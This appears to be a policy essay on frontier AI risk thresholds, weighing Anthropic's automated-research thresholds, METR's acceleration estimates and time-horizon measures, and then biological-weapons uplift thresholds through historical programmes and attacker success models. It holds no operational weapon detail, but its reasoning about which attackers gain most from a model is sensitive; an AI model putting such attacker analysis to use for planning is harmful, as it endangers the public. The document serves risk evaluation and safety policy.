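One of the two ways a model can cross Anthropic's threshold is by being able to replace the entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. If the staff cost $500 million a year, AI systems that could do the same work for $2.5 billion would count. A generous limit makes sense because a system that costs five times as much as the staff one year may be competitive the next.

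Testing one job at a time wouldn't settle whether a model had met this criterion. Suppose each of 200 researchers takes a month's leave in turn, and a model covers for each of them successfully. Each time, the other 199 are there to catch the model's mistakes, answer its questions and decide what it should work on. The 200 successes therefore wouldn't show what would happen if everyone left at once.

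The criterion can also be met too late, after AI has already sped up research a great deal. Models that can do 95% of the work but need people for the rest haven't replaced the staff, but people who spent all their time on the remaining 5% could get through up to 20 times as much work as before. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of such a speed-up before full automation.

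### Doubling the pace

The other way to cross the threshold is to double the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples the computing power used for training and makes algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so the effective scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

If computing power still only triples, the remaining factor of 27 has to come from better algorithms. That would take three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

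Researchers' output has to rise by even more, because they need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If only labour increases, algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of the increase. The table applies this to Anthropic's example.

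| Researchers' output | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly gain including computing power | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3-fold | 9-fold | Normal |
| Doubled | 4.7-fold | 14-fold | 1.2 times normal |
| Four times normal | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 times normal |
| Nine times normal | 27-fold | 81-fold | Twice normal |

Doubling everyone's output speeds up progress by only about 20%, and doubling the speed of progress takes nine times the output. Cotra estimates that it took four to nine times the output at first and perhaps takes ten times by now, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new one takes more work. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

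Increasing each researcher's output tenfold differs from hiring ten times as many researchers. Cotra, who works at METR, compares the tenfold increase in output to living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people. This follows from the research on teams, since ten researchers have to divide the work and agree on what to do next, while one who thinks ten times faster still has nobody to brief or persuade. Anyone writing a threshold as a number of researchers would therefore have to specify whether they meant a larger staff or more output per researcher.

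### Tests, surveys and lines of code

Without a direct test, Anthropic has relied on internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of its staff. The test suites are closest to an ordinary human baseline, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already maxed out most of them. A test that every new model passes can show that a model is good at small, well-defined pieces of research, but not how much of the staff's work those pieces make up.

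Surveys at least cover the whole job. According to wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, one Anthropic system card gave survey results in which heavy users of the model reported a median uplift of two times and a mean of over three, so a few people must have given very high figures. The "typical" researcher had either doubled or tripled their output, depending on which average you use.

In its May review, METR judged the February survey of 16 people to be weak evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence,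 including its own tests of the model.

People can also estimate their speedup accurately and still overstate how much more valuable AI makes their work. A later METR survey, in May 2026, separated speed (how much less time a task takes) from value (how much more useful the work is to the person's team). Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a charting tool in one hour instead of ten. The speed uplift is tenfold, but if the tool is worth only an hour's work, nobody would have built it without AI, and the researcher has gained nothing.

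Counting output has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that faster coding can raise the amount of code only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. If engineers used to spend half their time on meetings, design and waiting for results, even instant coding would only double the amount of code they ship. Faster coding alone could produce an eightfold rise only if everything else had taken no more than an eighth of their time. More likely, AI has also sped up some of the other work, and engineers now write code that wouldn't previously have been worth the effort.

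### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the pace itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

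METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence for this comes from an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

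METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. So if the doubling is real, it happened while the models were still far from replacing the staff, and Anthropic's first criterion would miss such a case.

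The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on a public version of the index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody credited AI assistance for that. Anthropic's single jump, in late 2025, may be the result of the same change in training, made later. This explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 when it included every developer's models, and METR's view that other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration. It doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI since then, though METR's reasons for believing in one are mostly secret.

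That secrecy is the assessment's main weakness. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump and no lasting acceleration. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Outsiders can check the rough size of the speed-up on the index but have to trust METR about its cause.

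The index also favours tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on them. Progress on choosing a research direction may not have sped up nearly as much.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators.

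METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

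The exact wording of the threshold matters a great deal when the estimate is so close to it. Anthropic requires progress to be twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and also twice as fast as its fastest earlier pace. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would still have been about 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI has multiplied the pace by only about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18), which is some way short of two. A comparison with the past alone gives 1.9, which is close enough to two that the true figure could easily be above it.

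But Anthropic's policy also covers a doubling that the company expects but hasn't yet observed. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and models still improving, it is hard to argue that a doubling is unlikely in the coming months. The case for acting now is therefore stronger than the case that the company has already crossed the threshold.

### What a time horizon measures

Another way to compare models with a research staff is by their time horizon, the measure that AISI uses for short cyber tasks. METR pays people to do each task and measures the task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

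METR's human baseline comes from individual professionals skilled in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They start without knowing the project, so METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. An AI company's own staff would usually be faster. If they needed a third of the time, a task that takes METR's contractors 27 hours would take the company's staff nine.

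*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025 on the tasks METR used then. At that pace, a slower human baseline that triples every time horizon brings each milestone forward by only about six months.

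Models usually matched or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and were also improving on work that is hard to score. They were much weaker at judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of METR's job, so the models failed a small test of whether they could replace someone on a research staff.

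### Can one person's long task stand in for a team's work?

If the trend continued at one doubling every 3.6 months, models would go from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month of 167 hours by about September 2027. A staff of 500 works roughly a million hours a year, and reaching that would take another 12 or 13 doublings, or nearly four more years.

The first calculation is reasonable if the trend holds, but the second makes no sense. A time horizon measures serial labour, where each step depends on the last, and 500 people working for a year don't produce a chain of work 500 years long. METR doesn't treat work as one long task if people could easily split it up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, for example, are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

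The longest chain in the staff's work might last a few months. If a manager could divide the rest into clear ten-hour pieces, a model with a 27-hour time horizon could already do many of them, and thousands of copies could work at once. Its time horizon would then greatly understate how close it is to replacing the staff.

It can also make the model look closer to a research staff than it is. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors at METR points out that all the tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work lasting months requires collaboration. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project without a manager's feedback, or only with regular feedback. The tests can't distinguish the two because no task involves repeated exchanges with a person.

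Reliability also matters more for a team. If a project needs ten pieces of work to succeed, and a model completes each one half the time, all ten will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Someone who checks the pieces can have the model try again, but retries don't help with every task. On tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A project with several pieces the model always fails would stall however often it tried.

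A better comparison would start from a real project. Suppose ten people at an AI company spent six months making a training method more efficient, and the company never published the result. The company could give a group of agents the same starting code and computing budget, then compare their result with the ten people's. The baseline would still be a team and not the whole staff, but the agents would have to divide up the work, drop bad ideas and combine their results. The company would have to keep the finished work out of the models' training data and out of the agents' reach.

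### TasteVal

A research staff also decides which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill on eight unpublished AI research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist attacks. The person or model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed AI coding agent does all the programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

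Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they began. At least two experts attempted each problem without AI help in designing or interpreting the experiments, and the best attempt at each problem became its baseline.

The score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a result and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

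| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 times the expert baseline (95% interval 1.15–4.37) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven problems) | 1.7 times (0.76–3.81) |
| Doubling time of the best models' multiplier, 2023 to December 2025 | 14 months |
| Doubling time since December 2025 | 3.0 months (1.7–5.0) |
| Doubling time of final results, regardless of computing used | 14.6 months throughout |

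This baseline is more demanding than a single top expert because it combines the best attempts on eight problems by different people, and perhaps no one person could have matched it on all eight. A company could reach it by giving every problem to several specialists and keeping the best result. Jaffe and Sherburn instead averaged the models' results over six runs on each problem. For the price of one expert's attempt, a developer could run Opus 5.5 about 30 times and keep the run with the best validation score.

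However, the rapid growth is only in the speed at which models reach a given result. The quality of their final results has improved at the same slower rate since 2023. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result into expert units. A model gets no extra credit for how far it exceeds Opus 5.0's final score, so the multiplier could rise quickly even if models were mostly getting faster at reaching results that Opus 5.0 could already reach. Faster results would still be valuable to a company short of computing power, but they aren't the same as discoveries its staff would have missed.

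The problems also came with a goal and quick, reliable scores. A research staff has to choose its problems and may wait weeks to learn whether an experiment was worthwhile, so Opus 5.5's lead could be much smaller or nonexistent in real research.

Even if the multiplier of 2.3 is accurate, it wouldn't double progress. In the simple model behind the earlier table, making every experiment 2.3 times as productive makes algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast (the square root of 2.3). If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, AI progress as a whole would be about 1.26 times as fast. An AI model could therefore choose experiments better than the best of several experts and still leave the company well short of its threshold, unless it also saved the staff a great deal of labour.

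## Should the comparison be with typical experts, top experts or teams?

People who disagree about the human baseline for biological weapons mostly disagree about who might attack and what is stopping them. If the main worry is a large number of amateurs who lack ordinary laboratory knowledge, a model becomes dangerous once it knows what a typical expert knows. If the main worry is a well-funded group that lacks one rare specialist, a model becomes dangerous once it can do that specialist's job. And if a weapon takes years of coordinated work by people with different skills, a model could outscore every individual and still not be enough to make the attack possible.

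### The case for typical experts

AI Frontiers argued in April 2025 that an ordinary virologist's skills are already enough to do serious harm. On this view, the risk depends on how many people have the skills, how many of them want to attack, and how bad an attack would be. The risk has been low because only a few hundred virologists come from top programmes, and they haven't wanted to cause a pandemic. A chatbot could offer similar skills to hundreds of millions of people.

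Suppose one person in a million would start a pandemic if they could. The chance that a group of 300 virologists includes such a person is 0.03%, while 300 million chatbot users would include about 300 such people.

AI Frontiers also warned that companies were starting to set their bars above real experts, so that a model as skilled as a working virologist would count as safe. OpenAI's bar on TroubleshootingBench, its test of unpublished laboratory procedures, is the 80th percentile of expert scores, so about four in five of the experts who took the test would fall short of it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) instead recommends average expert performance as the threshold for troubleshooting laboratory procedures. It averages the experts' error rates on two tests, which puts the bar at about 59% correct.

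An early threshold also gives developers time to prepare safeguards. They have to decide which questions a model should refuse, build training data, test filters and add them to every product. This work can take months, according to AI Frontiers. If developers wait for conclusive evidence of danger, the public can use the unprotected model in the meantime.

The main objection is that a person and a model with the same score aren't equally dangerous. A virologist who scores 25% also has laboratory skills and access to a laboratory, so a developer might reasonably allow a model a higher score. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that developers should study the whole chain of steps, in which getting information is an early stage and materials, equipment and laboratory work are also needed. Their conclusion that models posed no immediate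 risk relied on studies of much weaker models. But Active Site's trial supports their case for studying the whole chain, since models that outscored virologists didn't measurably help novices complete the core laboratory tasks.

The argument for typical experts can still hold despite this objection, because a model needs to pass on only a little of its skill. If each of the 300 willing users had a 0.1% chance of success, you would expect 0.3 attacks. The 300 virologists would account for only 0.0003, even if every one who wanted to attack succeeded. This thousandfold difference depends on how many people already have the skills. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access to materials. With that figure, the difference is only tenfold.

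### The case for top experts

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist, of whom there are few. Such a team can hire ordinary PhDs, so a model with ordinary expert knowledge adds little. The team also cannot copy an existing procedure, because nobody has made the weapon before.

Gekker and colleagues recommend testing for abilities that remove a bottleneck, cover the hardest part of the work or let attackers operate on a much larger scale. A substitute for a rare specialist would remove a bottleneck, cover the hardest part, or both, while a chatbot that gives ordinary expertise to millions of people would increase the scale. The arguments for comparing AI with top experts and with typical experts can therefore both be right, but for different threats.

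The history of weapons programmes suggests that expertise can be the bottleneck, but that eminent scientists may not have the right kind. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In the podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, from Hear This Idea, she describes a Soviet facility that opened in the 1970s with leading virologists and a famous director. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another facility trained them. The American programme started without such experience, and its scientists, many from top universities, told her they needed about two decades.

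The world's best academic virologist might therefore be unable to replace the specialist a weapons programme lacks. A model that matched this virologist might lack the same knowledge, especially if nobody published it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that experience with one dangerous microbe helps little with another, so the relevant top expert changes from project to project. Testing a model against a few eminent biologists could make it look closer to replacing the missing specialist than it is.

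A bar set at top experts can also be too high for less ambitious attacks. A group that wants to make a known weapon may be missing an ordinary specialist rather than a top expert. Defenders of the top-expert bar can reply that it applies only to novel weapons, and that frameworks have a lower threshold for known ones. This answers the objection if the lower threshold also covers capable groups. Anthropic's lower threshold covers people with basic technical backgrounds, so a group of professionals who lack one ordinary specialist could be covered by neither threshold.

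### The case for teams

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that intangible factors hold back small state programmes and terrorist groups as well as large programmes. These factors include how a programme organises its work and how its members share knowledge. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because people can't ask for help from colleagues they don't know exist.

Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and struggle to put it into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire's quality so good that Western scientists suspected them of lying. The trick was to grease the thread holding the crystal with oil from human skin. British scientists still needed about a year to get the same results after a former Soviet colleague showed them how to do it. A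 model could describe the trick in one sentence, but its users would still need about a year of practice.

Some knowledge is held collectively by a team. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments funded former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so they wouldn't take their skills to other countries. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first thought this was sensible, but later concluded that it was risky at institutes where the important knowledge was communal, because it kept whole teams together.

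She also asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon. The scientist first said it would be easy. But when she asked for a description of each stage, the scientist kept adding skills the terrorists would need, decided that no one person could have them all, and concluded that it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted similarly.

If this is right, a model that outscores the best individual could still be far from replacing a programme. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on the subject. In it, the political scientist Jacques Hymans calls the idea of a lone terrorist making a weapon of mass destruction at home "a complete Hollywood fantasy".

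But a model could also reduce the number of people a programme needs. Secret programmes often choose loyal people over competent ones. South Africa's, for example, put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. A model could give loyal amateurs some of the competence they lack, so fewer people would have to know the secret. It could make a small group much more dangerous long before it could outperform a complete team.

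Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that new tools help this much. According to a George Mason University summary (2024), she argues that they create new problems which require new expertise. In the podcast, she also doubted that a machine could judge whether cells look healthy as an experienced scientist does. That doubt looks weaker now that models outscore virologists on a test in which two thirds of the questions include an image. Her point about users is better supported, since the novices in Active Site's trial may have struggled to recognise wrong answers. She didn't rule out that AI could help, and wanted people to estimate how much it would help particular users.

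### What three cases show

The Soviet programme had skilled people and a lot of money but organised them badly. Eden and colleagues describe rigid planning, political interference and secrecy that led scientists to follow approved procedures and sometimes fake results. The programme still produced very large quantities of dangerous agents. Hymans thinks its size and fragmentation may have helped by making it harder for Moscow to control the scientists.

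Hymans also points out that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never defines success. An accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet by her account, the programme was still years from large-scale testing of its intended weapon. Military planners need a weapon that is predictable and doesn't harm their own troops, and some terrorists may care about neither. The failures of state programmes may therefore make mass killing look harder than it is.

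Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its chemical attacks killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Its several attempts to spread biological agents apparently harmed nobody.

Aum Shinrikyo's head of biology had trained in virology, but the cult was working with bacteria. CNAS's summary of *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) also reports that senior members exaggerated their progress to please the leader, and that fear of the police led the cult to shelve its programmes several times.

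Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, sees the cult's failure as a sign that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many people claim. But Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, suggests in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult failed as much through bungling as through the difficulty of the task, so a later group might do better.

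The cult lacked an ordinary bacteriologist, and a model at the level of a typical expert might have partly filled that gap. It would have helped less with the leaders' dishonesty, since people who exaggerate their progress have little reason to ask for an honest assessment. Bleek also thinks that if the cult had solved its first problem, later ones would probably have stopped it.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that one scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent them. The scientist had died in 2008, so the case never went to trial. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, which describes discussions with Swiss life scientists, reports the view that the letters are the only large-scale misuse of research so far.

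If the Justice Department was right, the attack needed only one person, but that person had years of specialist experience and access to a government laboratory. A model would have been little help to them. It might be more useful to the many laboratory workers who have access to equipment but lack some of the skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that safeguards on models work less well against insiders, who can get around checks that would stop an outsider.

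These cases don't favour any one comparison. The Soviet programme needed better organisation, Aum needed an ordinary specialist among other things, and the letters apparently needed one highly trained insider. Three cases are also far too few to show which kind of attacker is most likely in future.

### Broad help or rare expertise?

The same model can be very useful to one group and almost useless to another. Suppose, for example, that a project has five independent stages and a group of amateurs has a 30% chance of completing each. The group would finish the project about once in 400 attempts (0.3^5, or 0.24%). If a model raises the chance of completing one stage to 90%, the chance of finishing the project only triples, to 0.73%. If it raises the chance for every stage to 60%, the chance of finishing is 7.8%, or 32 times as high.

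A strong team might have a 90% chance of success at each of the first four stages but only 5% at the last, which needs a rare specialist, so it would finish 3.3% of the time. A model that could replace the specialist and raise that stage to 90% would bring the total to 59%, while one that was only reasonably good at the other stages would add almost nothing.

Amateurs therefore benefit most from a model that is fairly good at everything, while a strong team benefits most from one that is excellent at the skills the team lacks. A developer that tests only for world-leading expertise could miss the model that helps amateurs most.

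### Many small attackers or a few large programmes?

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the risk comes from poorly resourced people and groups. On this view, bioterrorism has been rare mainly because the technology was out of reach, and many people would have the motive to use it if AI made it accessible.

*Who Should We Fear More* uses a mathematical model of the steps that lead to a biological release, and finds that the answer depends on how many steps there are. When there are many, a powerful actor is the most likely culprit, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

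For example, suppose five large programmes each have an 80% chance of completing any given step of a project, and 1,000 small actors each have a 30% chance. If the project has ten steps, you would expect 0.54 successes from the large programmes and 0.006 from the small actors. If a technology removes five of the steps, you would expect 1.6 from the large programmes and 2.4 from the small actors.

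A model can also make the existing steps easier. In the next example, it triples both groups' overall chance of success.

| Attackers | Number | Success without the model | Success with the model | Extra attacks expected | Deaths per attack | Extra deaths expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small actors | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Large programmes | 5 | 10% | 30% | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

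The small actors add twice as many attacks as the large programmes, but the large programmes add 50 times as many deaths. With these success rates, the large programmes add more deaths whenever one of their attacks would kill more than twice as many people as a small actor's attack.

This assumes that everyone who makes a weapon uses it. A government might keep one as a deterrent. If only one in ten successful large programmes led to an attack, those programmes would still add 10,000 expected deaths, five times as many as the small actors would. But if a small group started a pandemic, the number of deaths would depend little on how much money the group had. If attacks by small and large actors were equally deadly, the small actors would again matter more.

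The number of attackers is just as uncertain. If only 100 small actors would seriously try, they would add 0.2 attacks, fewer than the large programmes would. Which human baseline makes more sense can therefore depend on how many people want to attack, and no test of a model can determine that.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that small improvements for states and similarly resourced groups could matter more in absolute terms, even if the relative gain is smaller. It recommends reporting uplift separately by user group and level of expertise. A developer that did this wouldn't have to assume that all the danger comes from one kind of attacker.

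### Two bars instead of one

A developer could set successive thresholds, with an early warning when a model matches typical experts and stronger action at a higher bar. Holden Karnofsky's list of possible tripwires, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), has a similar structure. One tripwire is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Another is the ability to help a moderately resourced state programme deploy far more damaging ones.

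When a model reaches the lower bar, the developer could build filters, start checking who uses the model for sensitive biology, and prepare trials with human participants. When it reaches the upper bar, the developer could restrict access further and protect the model against theft by well-funded attackers. The measures at the lower bar would be less burdensome, so a false alarm there would matter less.

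On the Virology Capabilities Test, a ladder would have worked fairly well. Models passed the median virologist 14 months before one matched the best team, which is probably long enough to build filters. But a single release may pass both bars, in which case the ladder gives no warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never solved AISI's hardest cyber range, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run two months later.

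The upper bar is also hard to choose. A team's score on the same written test would measure more of the same ability and give little evidence of whether a model can help a team. A trial in which expert teams work with and without the model would be better evidence. Such trials are slow, so the developer would have to start one when the model reached the lower bar and decide in advance what to do if a more capable model arrived before the results.

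### How large should the safety margin be?

Developers can act early without choosing a different human baseline by setting the threshold some margin below it. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest setting it well below expert level, for example halfway there. They consider this especially important for models whose weights the developer plans to release, because the developer can't take the weights back and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

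A threshold halfway to the expert score makes more sense if it is measured from what novices can do rather than from zero. Novices with the internet scored about 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test and virologists 22%, so the halfway point is about 13.5%. Starting from zero can set the threshold too low. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing scores 25% on average, so if experts score 45%, a model that guessed would usually cross a threshold of 22.5%.

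That leaves a margin of almost nine points, or roughly a year of progress at the pace between o3 and GPT-6 Astra. A developer that needs six months to prepare its safeguards could use about half that margin, plus an allowance for error in the test. So the right margin depends on how quickly models are improving and how quickly the developer can respond. Gekker and colleagues recommend including questions both at the critical level and somewhat below it, so that a developer can see when a model is approaching that level.

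Raman and colleagues also describe two ways to handle uncertainty in uplift studies. A developer can require either the average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the threshold. These rules can lead to different conclusions. Active Site's combined estimate was that models multiplied novices' success by 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the threshold were a doubling of success, the models would be below it under the first rule but not the second. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger study when the interval includes the threshold.

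Setting a threshold below the human baseline is more useful for abilities that models don't yet have, such as replacing the missing specialist in an expert team, than for tests where they already exceed the baseline. Leading models score so far above the average virologist that they would pass even if the threshold were halved.

### Thresholds without a human to match

A developer can also base its threshold on how much the model helps people or increases the risk, without comparing the model to anyone.

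In an uplift trial, the choice of control group matters most. Reflection AI compared its model Beam with an existing model, Kimi K3, in a small trial in which novices planned how to make a known biological weapon. Nine of the ten people using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi scored zero. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The many zeros partly support this, but if a model enabled one novice in ten to make progress, there would still be a 35% chance that nobody in a group of ten did.

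Raman and colleagues warn that comparing a new model only with existing ones can let the risk grow with each release. Anthropic's fixed 2023 comparison is meant to prevent this.

Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares with others, is closer to a risk threshold because it depends on additional expected harm. To apply it strictly, the company would need estimates like those in the table of small and large attackers, including the number of attackers and the deaths per attack.

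*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tries to derive such thresholds from evidence about past plots. It estimates the probability that an attack planned with a model's help would succeed, and compares the estimate with one of four thresholds between 4% and 55%. The model it tested exceeded only the threshold for radiological weapons, which was 7%.

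There have been too few past plots to provide a strong basis for precise thresholds. If a success rate of 4% came from one success in 25 plots, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. Raman and colleagues also expect estimates for rare catastrophes to give a broad range instead of a clear line. Gekker and colleagues therefore prefer thresholds based on capabilities, because experts can more easily agree on whether a model has reached them. But setting such a threshold still requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. A developer could estimate the risk first, use the estimate to choose a test score, and fix that score before testing the model.

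Directly measuring the risk from small actors would be nearly impossible. A trial would need about 7,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in their success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. For the large programmes in the same example, whose success rate rises from 10% to 30%, it would need about 60 teams in each group.

Developers can test each stage separately, where success is more common, but they can't multiply the success rates to estimate how many people would complete every stage. In Active Site's trial, 55%, 18% and 12% of the novices without models completed the three core tasks. If success at one task had nothing to do with success at another, 1.2% would have completed all three. But 6.6% did, more than five times as many, presumably because people who were good at one task tended to be good at the others.
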